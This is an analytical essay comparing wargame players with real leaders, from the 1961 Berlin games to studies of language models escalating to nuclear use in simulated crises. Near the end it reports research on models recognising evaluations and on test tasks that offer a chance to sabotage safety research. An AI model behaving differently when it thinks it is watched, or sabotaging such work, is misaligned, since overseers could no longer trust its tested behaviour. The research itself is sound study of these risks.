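
In August 1961, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. On August 22, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, invited senior officials to a crisis game about the city. *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961) gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" because misunderstandings about a Berlin wargame could have been very damaging then. The proposed players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. According to the archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), officials from the White House, State Department and Defense Department played four moves on September 8–11, and a second game followed at Camp David, the presidential retreat, at the end of the month.

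Thomas Schelling ran the games with Alan Ferguson. Both described them nearly three decades later at a Harvard seminar, in a discussion transcribed in *Living in the Question?* (Gould, 2003). Ferguson said the most striking result was "our inability to get a fight started". The control team had to invent accidents and misunderstandings, or the crisis would have died down by noon on Saturday. Schelling and Ferguson had originally wanted to study how the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, would behave as war approached, but the players never came close to using the bombers.

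A participant in official games of the early 1960s told WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that the control team's tricks rarely provoked aggressive moves, because senior officials would not do in a game what they considered reckless in real life. This account resembles Schelling's so closely that it may not be independent evidence.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming archive at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, agrees that the Camp David game ended close to the status quo and without nuclear war. But she reports some conventional violence between the two sides, while Schelling recalled that the red team never took military action. Memories may have faded, or the two accounts may describe different games.

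The real crisis also ended without a war, so in that respect the players behaved much as the leaders did. In late October, armed American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Berlin Wall, with instructions to fire in certain circumstances, but both sides withdrew.

Their reasons may have differed, though. Ferguson remembered both teams as fearing that a tough move would start an escalation nobody could stop. But Sergo Mikoyan, whose father was a senior Soviet leader, told the seminar that Moscow had not thought the Berlin conflict very dangerous. David Welch, another participant, reported that Soviet sources described Berlin as a place where Khrushchev could apply pressure now and then for small diplomatic gains. Americans played the Soviet side at Camp David and brought American fears to the role. When Schelling described the red team's objectives,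 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann replied that he had just been persuaded that Americans should not play Soviets. Schelling still thought the arrangement was instructive, because the teams misread each other's signals even though all the players were American.

Ash Carter, later secretary of defense, suggested another reason the games stayed calm. Teams tended to choose tough measures that took effect slowly and mild ones that the other side noticed at once, so each team felt it was being firm but looked conciliatory to its opponent. If Carter was right, a weekend game may end before its most provocative moves take effect, and so look more peaceful than a crisis that lasts several months.

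These games leave nearly the opposite impression from the three that Averch and Lavin studied, although all were about Europe and came from the same small circle of RAND designers. At Camp David, officials resisted every attempt to start a fight. In the later games, RAND analysts moved to high levels of violence after a few exchanges. The players and scenarios both differed, so it's hard to say why the results did. Depending on which set they cited, someone could argue that players are more aggressive than leaders or just as cautious.

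### Why one match proves little

Nitze warned in his invitation that a single game "could not prove much". He instructed the teams to find the best strategies available to each side, not to predict or imitate what the two governments would do, so the game was not meant to match history.

Most crises end without a major war, so a peaceful game will usually match the real outcome whether or not the players behave like leaders. Suppose leaders facing a Berlin crisis would start a war 5 percent of the time. If players would do the same, a single game has a 95 percent chance of ending peacefully. If players would start a war 30 percent of the time, the chance is still 70 percent. A peaceful game is only about 1.4 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is weak evidence that players behave like leaders.

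Games may also influence the leaders whose behavior researchers compare with game play. Schneider reports that players applied what they had learned from a game at Camp David to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. If the game made them more cautious, their restraint in 1962 does not independently confirm that the game was realistic.

These games also left out the person who would have given the final order. Schelling did not want a president to play, because the other players would be watching what he would do in a crisis. Robert Kennedy nevertheless agreed in late 1963 to ask his brother about joining a two-day exercise on nuclear alerts, but President Kennedy was assassinated three weeks later.

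Repeating a game under varied conditions would help, but designers seldom made this possible. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game that researchers could rerun after changing important variables, and presents this as a departure from traditional political-military games.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The SIGMA games, which the Pentagon ran between 1962 and 1967, are the most famous case of wargames anticipating a real conflict. Their players included Bundy, General Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, report that the games kept ending the same way even when the players, rules and scenarios changed. The American team bombed North Vietnam but could not make it give up, and the war became long and costly.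 The first game, in 1962, led to the conclusion that any American troops sent to Vietnam would "be there for some time".

The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, and the war went much as the games had suggested. The players had chosen to bomb, as the real government later did, and the bombing failed in both the games and the war.

The players' decision to bomb bears on the player-leader gap, but it is not surprising, because they were partly rehearsing official plans. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes a game meant to test strategies the United States was already considering, with players from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The bombing failed in the game, a result that depended on what the red team could endure and how the control team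 judged the damage. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, but events supported the control team. Still, a control team can be right about the effects of bombing even if its players order bombing more or less readily than a president would.

The games did not match the Vietnam War in every respect. In 1966, the control staff thought that public opinion might matter more than the American team had assumed. Two years later, opposition to the war helped persuade President Johnson not to run again. This fits the complaint that games leave out too much domestic politics, at least for wars that last years.

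John McCone, the CIA director, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both wrote that playing the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball asked why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they would not work. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached President Johnson. Losing a simulated war may make players more cautious than a president who has not had that experience, even if they would have made the same decision at the start.

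However, historians remember the SIGMA games because those games correctly anticipated something important. To judge how well wargames anticipate real decisions, researchers would also need to count the forgotten games that were wrong, which Schneider and Ganz do not attempt.

### An argument among insiders

The people who built these games disagreed about how realistic they were. In 1964, Robert Levine, Schelling and Jones debated the question in a series of drafts circulated by internal mail at RAND. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

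Levine, who had taken part in the European games, objected that they combined "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from current events, with "ersatz people", meaning players unlike the people they represent. He doubted that such games could produce even worthwhile hypotheses. He also worried that players would come to see a plausible scenario as probable, and that readers would take a game's result as a confirmed conclusion about policy.

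Jones answered the point about history by saying that a designer could start from that day's newspapers and add only the next few years' equipment, since disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus were likely to last. He admitted this was imperfect but thought it better than planning to fight the last war again.

Schelling defended wargames on the grounds that they involve at least two groups that plan separately and cannot see each other's information. This produces real misunderstandings, threats and bargaining, which one person writing a scenario cannot create. A planner needs another team to find out whether a signal is as obvious as it seems, just as someone who has hidden a face in a picture needs to show it to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find.

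Schelling's argument is convincing, but wargame players are still stand-ins for real leaders. Two teams of analysts can genuinely misunderstand each other and still be much more or less willing to fight than two governments would be.

### Zero nuclear wars and what they can tell us

Researchers could compare rates of behavior such as nuclear use across many games and crises, instead of matching one game with one crisis. No leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945, an absence that *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) examines. This record is weaker evidence that real leaders are extremely restrained than it is often taken to be.

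Suppose that nuclear weapons have the same probability p of being used in each of n crises, and that the crises are independent. The chance that nobody uses them in any of the crises is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is compatible with zero uses at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher, an unbroken record of non-use would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

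| Number of comparable crises | Highest rate compatible with no nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

The answer depends heavily on how many crises count. Hannes Adomeit, a German scholar of Soviet foreign policy, told the Harvard seminar that a crisis requires a threat to vital interests, a risk of conflict and time pressure. By that definition he found only three between the United States and the Soviet Union: Berlin in 1948, Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. A broader list could include confrontations between other nuclear powers, or wars such as Korea and Vietnam in which a nuclear state fought a country without nuclear weapons. Researchers also disagree about where one crisis ends and the next begins. At the same seminar, the former State Department official Raymond Garthoff noted that the Berlin crisis could be dated to a few months of 1961 or to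 the whole period from 1958 to 1971.

The crises were not independent either. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced each other over both Berlin and Cuba, and Adomeit argued that success with the Berlin Wall may have encouraged Khrushchev to take a risk in Cuba. Leaders can also learn from a frightening crisis. Twenty crises that influence one another may provide much less information than twenty independent ones.

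The starting date also matters, because a count that begins after August 1945 leaves out President Truman, the only leader who has ordered a nuclear attack. Leaving him out is reasonable because Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning would remove Korea and Vietnam from the list.

Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games at MIT that Reid Pauly examined, or 8 percent. With so few games, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 25 percent. If there have been twenty comparable crises, the rate for leaders could be from zero to 14 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the rate for players could be higher than the rate for leaders, lower or the same.

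Lower thresholds of escalation would be more informative, because governments have mobilized troops, imposed blockades and fired on one another's forces often enough for researchers to estimate rates above zero. To compare those rates with wargame play, researchers would still have to find games and crises that began in similar circumstances.

### Worse starting points and surviving witnesses

That condition is hard to meet, because wargames usually begin at a level of escalation that most crises never reach. Nitze specified that the Berlin game should open with a military step imminent or already under way. Designers have practical reasons for this, since busy officials will not give up a weekend for a game in which the dispute subsides.

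Suppose that 90 of 100 real crises are minor and carry no risk of nuclear use, and that leaders would use nuclear weapons a quarter of the time in the other ten. The average rate would be 2.5 percent, but there would be a 6 percent chance that all 100 crises passed without nuclear use, so a record of no use would not rule out this scenario at the usual 95 percent standard. If players used nuclear weapons in a quarter of games that began in one of the ten severe situations, they would look ten times as aggressive as leaders overall, even though leaders in those situations would use them at the same rate.

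Another complication is that we can study only the crises that the world survived. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in a large nuclear war, there might be no researchers to record it. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modeled that crisis as a contest in brinkmanship, in which each side makes threats that would hurt both if carried out, and their results suggest it came very close to disaster. According to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter about Nitze's career, he supported more brutal action against Cuba that would have led Soviet forces to use nuclear weapons against American troops there. If Kennedy had taken that advice, the record of real crises would include nuclear use.

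Nitze is also one of the few people whose conduct can be compared in a game and a crisis. Schelling recalled that people like Nitze played the Soviet side cautiously, as they thought a wise Soviet leader would. In October 1962, Nitze was less cautious on behalf of his own country. This hints that games can be calmer than real crises, but Nitze played a different government in the game and was only an adviser in the crisis.

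We can estimate how much survivorship matters. Let s be the chance that researchers would still be around to count the crises if nuclear weapons had been used in at least one of them, and let q = (1 − p)ⁿ be the chance that they were never used. Among the possible histories that leave someone to study them, the share with no nuclear use is

q / (q + s(1 − q)).

With twenty crises, the highest compatible rate is 14 percent if s is 1, as before, 17 percent if s is one half, and 23 percent if s is one tenth. If nuclear use always left nobody to study it, the record would be clean whatever the true rate, so it would provide no evidence about that rate. Some philosophers reject this way of adjusting for the existence of observers. Even those who accept it should expect a moderate correction, because many forms of nuclear use, such as a single strike on a fleet at sea, would leave many witnesses.

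### Do leaders feel the stakes?

The argument that leaders would be more restrained than players assumes that leaders grasp what a nuclear strike would do. Slovic and Lin (2026) doubt this in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that psychic numbing affects leaders too, so a million deaths can seem like just a number. In a crisis, goals such as saving troops or ending a war are easy to imagine and may draw attention away from remote consequences such as famine.

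The evidence comes from the survey experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could instead support a nuclear strike on a city, which would end the war sooner and spare American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it. In a separate group told it would kill 2 million, support was only 4 percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent.

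The participants then reconsidered after seeing both strikes together. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, so people could tell the strikes apart when they could compare them. But support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate. A president choosing from a list of military options is in a similar position, as are wargame players choosing from a list of orders. The length of the list may affect their choices more than the number of lives at risk does.

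Something similar may have happened when nuclear weapons were used in war. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* summarizes an earlier argument by Slovic and Lin that the pull of an immediate, prominent goal probably influenced the Truman administration's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This interpretation was made long after the bombings and is difficult to test.

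If leaders are numb to large numbers of deaths, the absence of real deaths in a wargame creates a smaller gap between players and leaders than Rubel and others have assumed. The survey cannot show that leaders are numb, because its participants were members of the public. Their indifference to whether 100,000 or 2 million imaginary people died might itself be a form of hypothetical bias. A president would also have advisers describing the targets and would know that the order would be carried out.

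## Which human yardstick the language-model studies use

The record of real crises is too limited to show how often leaders would use nuclear weapons, so anyone who calls a language model too ready to escalate needs another standard of human behavior. In most of the best-known studies, no people played the game. The researchers compared the models with one another, with wargames from the 1950s, or with the behavior of real states, none of which has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

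### Eight nations and no people

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight imaginary nations, all run by the same language model. The nations were named after colors and had simplified versions of real countries' histories. Some wanted to change the international order and others wanted to keep it. For 14 turns, each representing a day, every nation could exchange messages and take up to three other actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. A separate model summarized the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully, and others after one nation had invaded another or launched a cyberattack on it.

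The researchers tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and calculated an escalation score from the severity of their actions. All five escalated to some degree, most of them even from the peaceful start. The nations tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) described all five as "prone to sudden, even nuclear, escalation" without mentioning how rare the nuclear cases were.

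These results compare the models with their own starting point. If a peaceful world becomes more hostile over 14 days, the models have escalated, but people running the same eight nations might have done so too. For a human comparison, Rivera and colleagues cite Emery's history of wargaming at RAND as evidence that computer models escalated more than human players. But both RAND games Emery compared had human players, so comparing them does not give a rate of human escalation for judging a language model.

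### Experts and models in the same crisis

The Taiwan game is an exception, because 48 teams of experts faced the same choices as the models. Lamparth and colleagues report in their abstract that experts and models agreed considerably but also differed significantly, and that the models "can be more aggressive". Payne summarizes the same study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive than human participants", but the detailed results fit the abstract better.

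The game had 21 possible actions across its two moves. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to order American forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI defense system choose targets, as long as a human decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three favored a surge in weapons production, but their other differences from the experts formed no clear pattern.

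Matching the experts on more actions did not make a model safer. GPT-3.5 matched them on the most actions, yet it ordered American ships to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either other model. The count of matches weights that order the same as a decision to gather intelligence.

The second move best supports Payne's summary. The table shows the probability that a team's second move was aggressive, given its first.

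| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Experts who began with restraint were more likely than the models to stay restrained. The difference from GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, but the differences from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are harder to attribute to chance. Part of the gap may reflect the number of options selected, since the models selected more than the experts did and 12 of the 14 options in the second move count as aggressive.

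The overall score also depended on how long a discussion between team members the models wrote out before deciding. With longer discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive and came closer to the experts, which implies that they were less aggressive than the experts without them. GPT-4o tended to exceed the experts' score as its discussions grew longer. The same study could therefore support a claim that models are less aggressive than people, about as aggressive, or more aggressive, depending on the model and the prompt.

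All three models responded to whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo, as the experts did. This contradicts Payne's further claim that the models could not represent differences between opponents. Changing the description of the models' own side had no significant effect, even when the researchers described every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. Researchers therefore cannot simply rewrite these descriptions to find out how a different group of experts would behave.

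Lamparth and colleagues also compared treatment effects by varying China's intentions, the accuracy of the AI system and the training of its crew. The experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded only to China's intentions, while GPT-3.5 also responded to crew training. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only one of the three features affected the experts.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a smaller exercise at George Mason University that allowed another direct comparison. A human team and an AI system each played the U.S. National Security Council. The human team decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan governs. But it chose to escort ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite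 an act of war.

The team playing China was more willing to move aggressively against the AI council, apparently because it thought the council wanted to minimize confrontation. The two councils therefore faced different crises. A cautious player whose opponent exploits that caution can end up in a more violent game than a bold player would. The Taiwan game avoids this problem by scripting the second move.

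### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne's February 2026 study produced the most alarming figures. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each game, the two players led nuclear powers loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. One power had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

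On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. "When losing, they escalated or died trying," Payne wrote in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up about 7 percent of all choices.

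### What the 95 percent counts

The 95 percent figure refers to nuclear signaling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were being considered, in King's College London's news page, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. According to that page, both sides engaged in signaling in 95 percent of games, and tactical use was less common. Payne's paper contains both statements, which are compatible if one counts games and the other counts players.

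Each model appears 14 times in the results, because a game it plays against itself counts as two appearances. The 21 games give 42 appearances in total. Payne's percentages imply the following numbers.

| Threshold | Games in which at least one side reached it | Appearances in which a model reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | 21 of 21 (100%) | 41 of 42 (98%) |
| Tactical use | 20 of 21 (95%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
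| Strategic threat | 16 of 21 (76%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |

Both sides reached nuclear signaling in 20 of the 21 games, which is also 95 percent. In the remaining game, one model never did. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one game, though the share of players who used them was lower. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted all 40 turns.

Even "tactical use" includes threats, because it covers every action at or above 450 on Payne's ladder, and two of those actions are threats to destroy cities. Payne notes three cases in which a model made such a threat without the nuclear threshold having been crossed. If nobody used a weapon later in those games, actual use occurred in at least 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent. That is still a high rate, but a careful comparison with people would need to count strikes and threats separately.

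### Choices and accidents

The simulation itself caused some of the escalation. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signaling or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising that action by one to three rungs as a simulated accident. At 10 percent per action, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and affected 46 actions, about 7 percent of the total. In the worst case, an accident could turn a decision to move tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front into a nuclear strike.

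Payne separates choices from accidents for full strategic exchanges, but not for tactical nuclear use. Models reached a full strategic exchange in three of their 42 appearances, twice by accident (both GPT-5.2) and once by choice (Gemini). The models' written reasoning shows that some nuclear strikes were deliberate, but it doesn't show in how many games a model would have crossed the nuclear threshold if the simulation had always carried out its choices.

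Subtracting the accidents from the count would not fully solve this, because the accidents also influenced later decisions. Only the affected side was told that its action was unintended. No model passed this on to its opponent, although Payne had prompted the models to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. An accident could therefore provoke a deliberate nuclear reply. Researchers would need to rerun the games without accidents to find out how much this matters.

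### A game in which the higher move gains ground

The rules also favored escalation. After each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had taken the more severe action, in proportion to the difference. In simplified form, A's gain in territory is

ΔT = c(a − b),

where a and b are the two actions' values on the ladder and c is a positive constant. Whatever B does, A gains more territory by choosing a higher action. A side won outright when its advantage reached five points, and in games with a deadline the side with more territory at the end won.

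Payne's full rules are more complicated. For example, nuclear combat destroys both sides' forces, so escalating can weaken a side militarily. But another rule makes it more attractive to be the first to use a nuclear weapon. A threat to destroy cities has its full territorial effect only after one side has used a nuclear weapon, and until then it has the effect of a much lower rung. The models were not shown the values of the actions, but they saw how territory changed after every turn and could learn which actions gained ground.

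The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, the briefing mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that, with the nation facing destruction, "all options must be considered". Human players might also escalate after reading these briefings, but nobody has asked any to play the game.

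The rules also make the lack of concessions less surprising, since a player who conceded lost territory and earned no reward. Still, people sometimes concede under pressure. In one of the RAND games that Averch and Lavin studied, the red team offered to accept the other side's terms, and in 1962 Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. If human players in Payne's game conceded even occasionally, they would differ from the models in a way that the rules alone could not explain.

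GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with one. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on the ladder, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole cause. Without human players, we also cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 reacts to deadlines more strongly than people would or about the same.

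### The nuclear taboo as a yardstick

Payne's human standard is the nuclear taboo, the idea that a moral norm has helped keep states from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne writes that the models' rates of nuclear use are remarkably high by historical standards. The models seemed to draw the line at all-out nuclear war, whereas people have drawn it at any nuclear use. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but accepts that survivorship bias may make the taboo look stronger than it is.

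This standard compares models in a game that rewards escalation with leaders in crises that did not reward it. Other human games produce very different yardsticks. Players used nuclear weapons in 8 percent of the MIT games and in 73 percent of games of SIGNAL, which also has fixed rules and rewards players for holding territory.

SIGNAL's games are also much shorter than Payne's, which lasted almost 16 turns on average. If SIGNAL's risk of first nuclear use, about 22 percent per round before the last, stayed constant for 16 rounds, people would use nuclear weapons in

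1 − 0.78¹⁶ ≈ 98%

of games, slightly more than Payne's models did. The calculation is crude, because the risk might change in a longer game and the models may have crossed the threshold early in theirs. The two games also differ in many other ways. But it does mean that near-universal nuclear use, on its own, does not show that the models behaved differently from people.

### What happens when a player has a goal

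League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes more from the game than from the models. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had language models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The models could write any move they liked, as in a free-form wargame, and set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

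In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They propose that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them, not because of a general disposition to escalate.

League and Dawson stress that they had "just a few runs each" and cannot rule out other explanations. If a version had three runs, for example, and all ended peacefully, that result would be compatible with a true rate of nuclear use as high as 63 percent. Their design also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's models chose from a menu, and they had objectives. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

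They suggest a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying whether moves come from a menu or are free-form, and whether the goal is set or left to the model. This would show the effect of each feature and whether they reinforce each other. Adding human players to the same four versions would show whether an order to win makes people escalate as much as it does models. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake a difference in instructions for a difference between people and machines.

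League and Dawson think researchers should judge AI players against human play, not perfection. They also consider historical cases as a yardstick, but a model may already know what happened in them. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. A model that behaves like Kennedy in a simulated Cuban missile crisis may likewise be recalling what Kennedy did, so we would learn little from the match about how it would act in a new crisis.

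### Evidence about models or about people

Panda and Reddie go beyond asking for better comparisons and call it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames, because a wargame is a way to study how people think. League and Dawson reply that AI may soon take part in real decisions, so wargames should study any decision maker, human or not. But both pairs agree that games between models are poor evidence about how people would fight a war.

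Thousands of further games between models therefore could not narrow the player-leader gap. They would only measure the models' own behavior more precisely.

Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might escalate more than people. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from is about threats and resolve, and less of it is about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials may express their doubts only in private. Models therefore learn from an unrepresentative record of what leaders think.

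If this explanation is right, models may resemble strategists' writing more than their conduct, because they were trained on the strategists' bold articles but perhaps on few records of their cautious play. Davison had noticed the same difference between writing and play among the players at RAND. Panda and Reddie present their explanation as plausible but unproven. League and Dawson's games count somewhat against it, because models with the same kind of training reached peaceful outcomes when nobody had told them to win.

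### A benchmark without a right answer

The largest study uses no human standard. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presents NDM Bench, a set of test questions from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation. In those, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and the wording, asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers in all.

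On the escalation questions, the Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23 percent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Jensen and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the nuclear taboo. Payne found models alarming by the same standard.

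Part of the contrast comes from counting single answers instead of whole games. But game length cannot easily explain the results for GPT-5.2, which was in both studies. Payne's games with deadlines averaged about 11 turns. Even if GPT-5.2 had a 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would have used nuclear weapons in only about 20 percent of such games. It crossed Payne's tactical threshold in all eight of its games with deadlines, although that threshold includes some threats and accidents. This suggests that something about Payne's game, such as its deadlines, opponents or rewards, made the model much more willing to escalate, as League and Dawson suspected.

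Jensen and colleagues say they have neither correct answers nor human answers to compare the models' responses with. They left out a human baseline because experts can disagree sharply, so they would have needed responses from a wide range of people. The benchmark can therefore show that GLM chooses nuclear options more often than ERNIE, but not whether either chooses them more often than people would. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a verdict on any model.

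The researchers recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. This would be valuable, but the yardstick would come from a survey rather than a wargame, and Reddie and Goldblum's results suggest that the two can differ greatly. Experts would also need to answer some questions more than once, because nobody knows how consistent they would be. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts.

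A single human average would not be enough to judge the models either. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some differences may be appropriate. To judge the North Korean figure, researchers would need people who can predict what North Korea's leaders would do. A panel of American experts would face Stanley Hoffmann's objection to Americans playing Soviets.

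## Whether language models act differently when stakes are described as real

Experts' answers to the same scenarios would show how people and models compare when nothing is at stake. The comparison might be different in a real crisis, because real stakes might change people's behavior more than a model's, or the reverse.

Let D be the model's escalation rate in a game minus the human players' rate. Let m be the model's rate in the game minus its rate in a real crisis, and let h be the player-leader gap. In a real crisis, the model's rate would differ from the leaders' rate by

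D − m + h.

A shared game measures only D, which equals the difference in a real crisis if m and h are equal. Suppose again that a model opens fire in 60 percent of games and human players do so in 40 percent, so D is 20 points. If real stakes lowered both rates by 15 points, the difference would stay at 20. If they lowered only the human rate by 15 points, the difference would grow to 35. If they lowered the model's rate by 30 points and the human rate by 10, both rates would be 30 percent, leaving no difference.

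Nobody knows h for a nuclear crisis, and nobody has seen a language model command a country's forces in one, so m is unknown too. But researchers can repeatedly change what they tell a model about the stakes, so m is easier to investigate than h.

### What "real" can mean to a model

Wargame players know they are in a game, and a president knows when a crisis is real, but a language model receives a description in both cases. The description may call an invented crisis real, and the model may respond to a real one as if it were invented, so telling a model that the stakes are real may not change whether it treats the situation as a test.

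Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, expressed or detectable, that it is being tested rather than used for real. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several models passages in the style of either AI researchers or ordinary users, then asked whether the exchange was an evaluation. Even when the instructions described it as real use, the models answered "evaluation" 15 to 55 percent of the time. The researchers' style raised the rate by 13 to 27 points. The question may have raised suspicion, since ordinary users seldom ask it. Still, a wargame briefing with background notes and a fixed list of orders looks much more like a researcher's work than a casual request, so one sentence calling the crisis real may do little to keep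 a model from treating it as an evaluation.

The task itself can also make a model suspect a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate this suspicion from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. Their team at the UK government's AI Security Institute built a convincing imitation of a coding assistant's working environment. When the tasks were ordinary coding jobs, even the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the tasks gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, the same environment seemed more like a test to them.

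A model would probably also identify a request to decide on a nuclear strike as a likely test, however realistic the briefing. Souly and colleagues point out that this need not invalidate a test. If a task looks like a test wherever it appears, a model would be just as likely to identify it as one when the task was real, so its behavior in the test could still be a fair guide. This is a concern in a crisis, because a model might treat a real war as an exercise.

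### Gambles with consequences attached

The most detailed evidence on models and described stakes comes from gambles. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) adapted the economists' method of offering people a series of lotteries. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of a higher or a lower payoff. The researchers varied the sure amount to find the certainty equivalent, the amount at which a model is indifferent between the two. The further this is below the gamble's average payoff, the more cautious the model.

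In the first version, Mikaelson and colleagues used a gamble worth ten tokens on average, with tokens being an invented currency that had no value outside the game. They then added a short explanation of what the final number of tokens would determine. For an AI recipient, the total set either how many extra processor cores it would get or how strongly the researchers would steer its later answers toward helpfulness. A human recipient would get $10 per token. The researchers wanted to know whether the description alone would change the models' choices, and were not trying to convince the models that anyone would deliver these payoffs.

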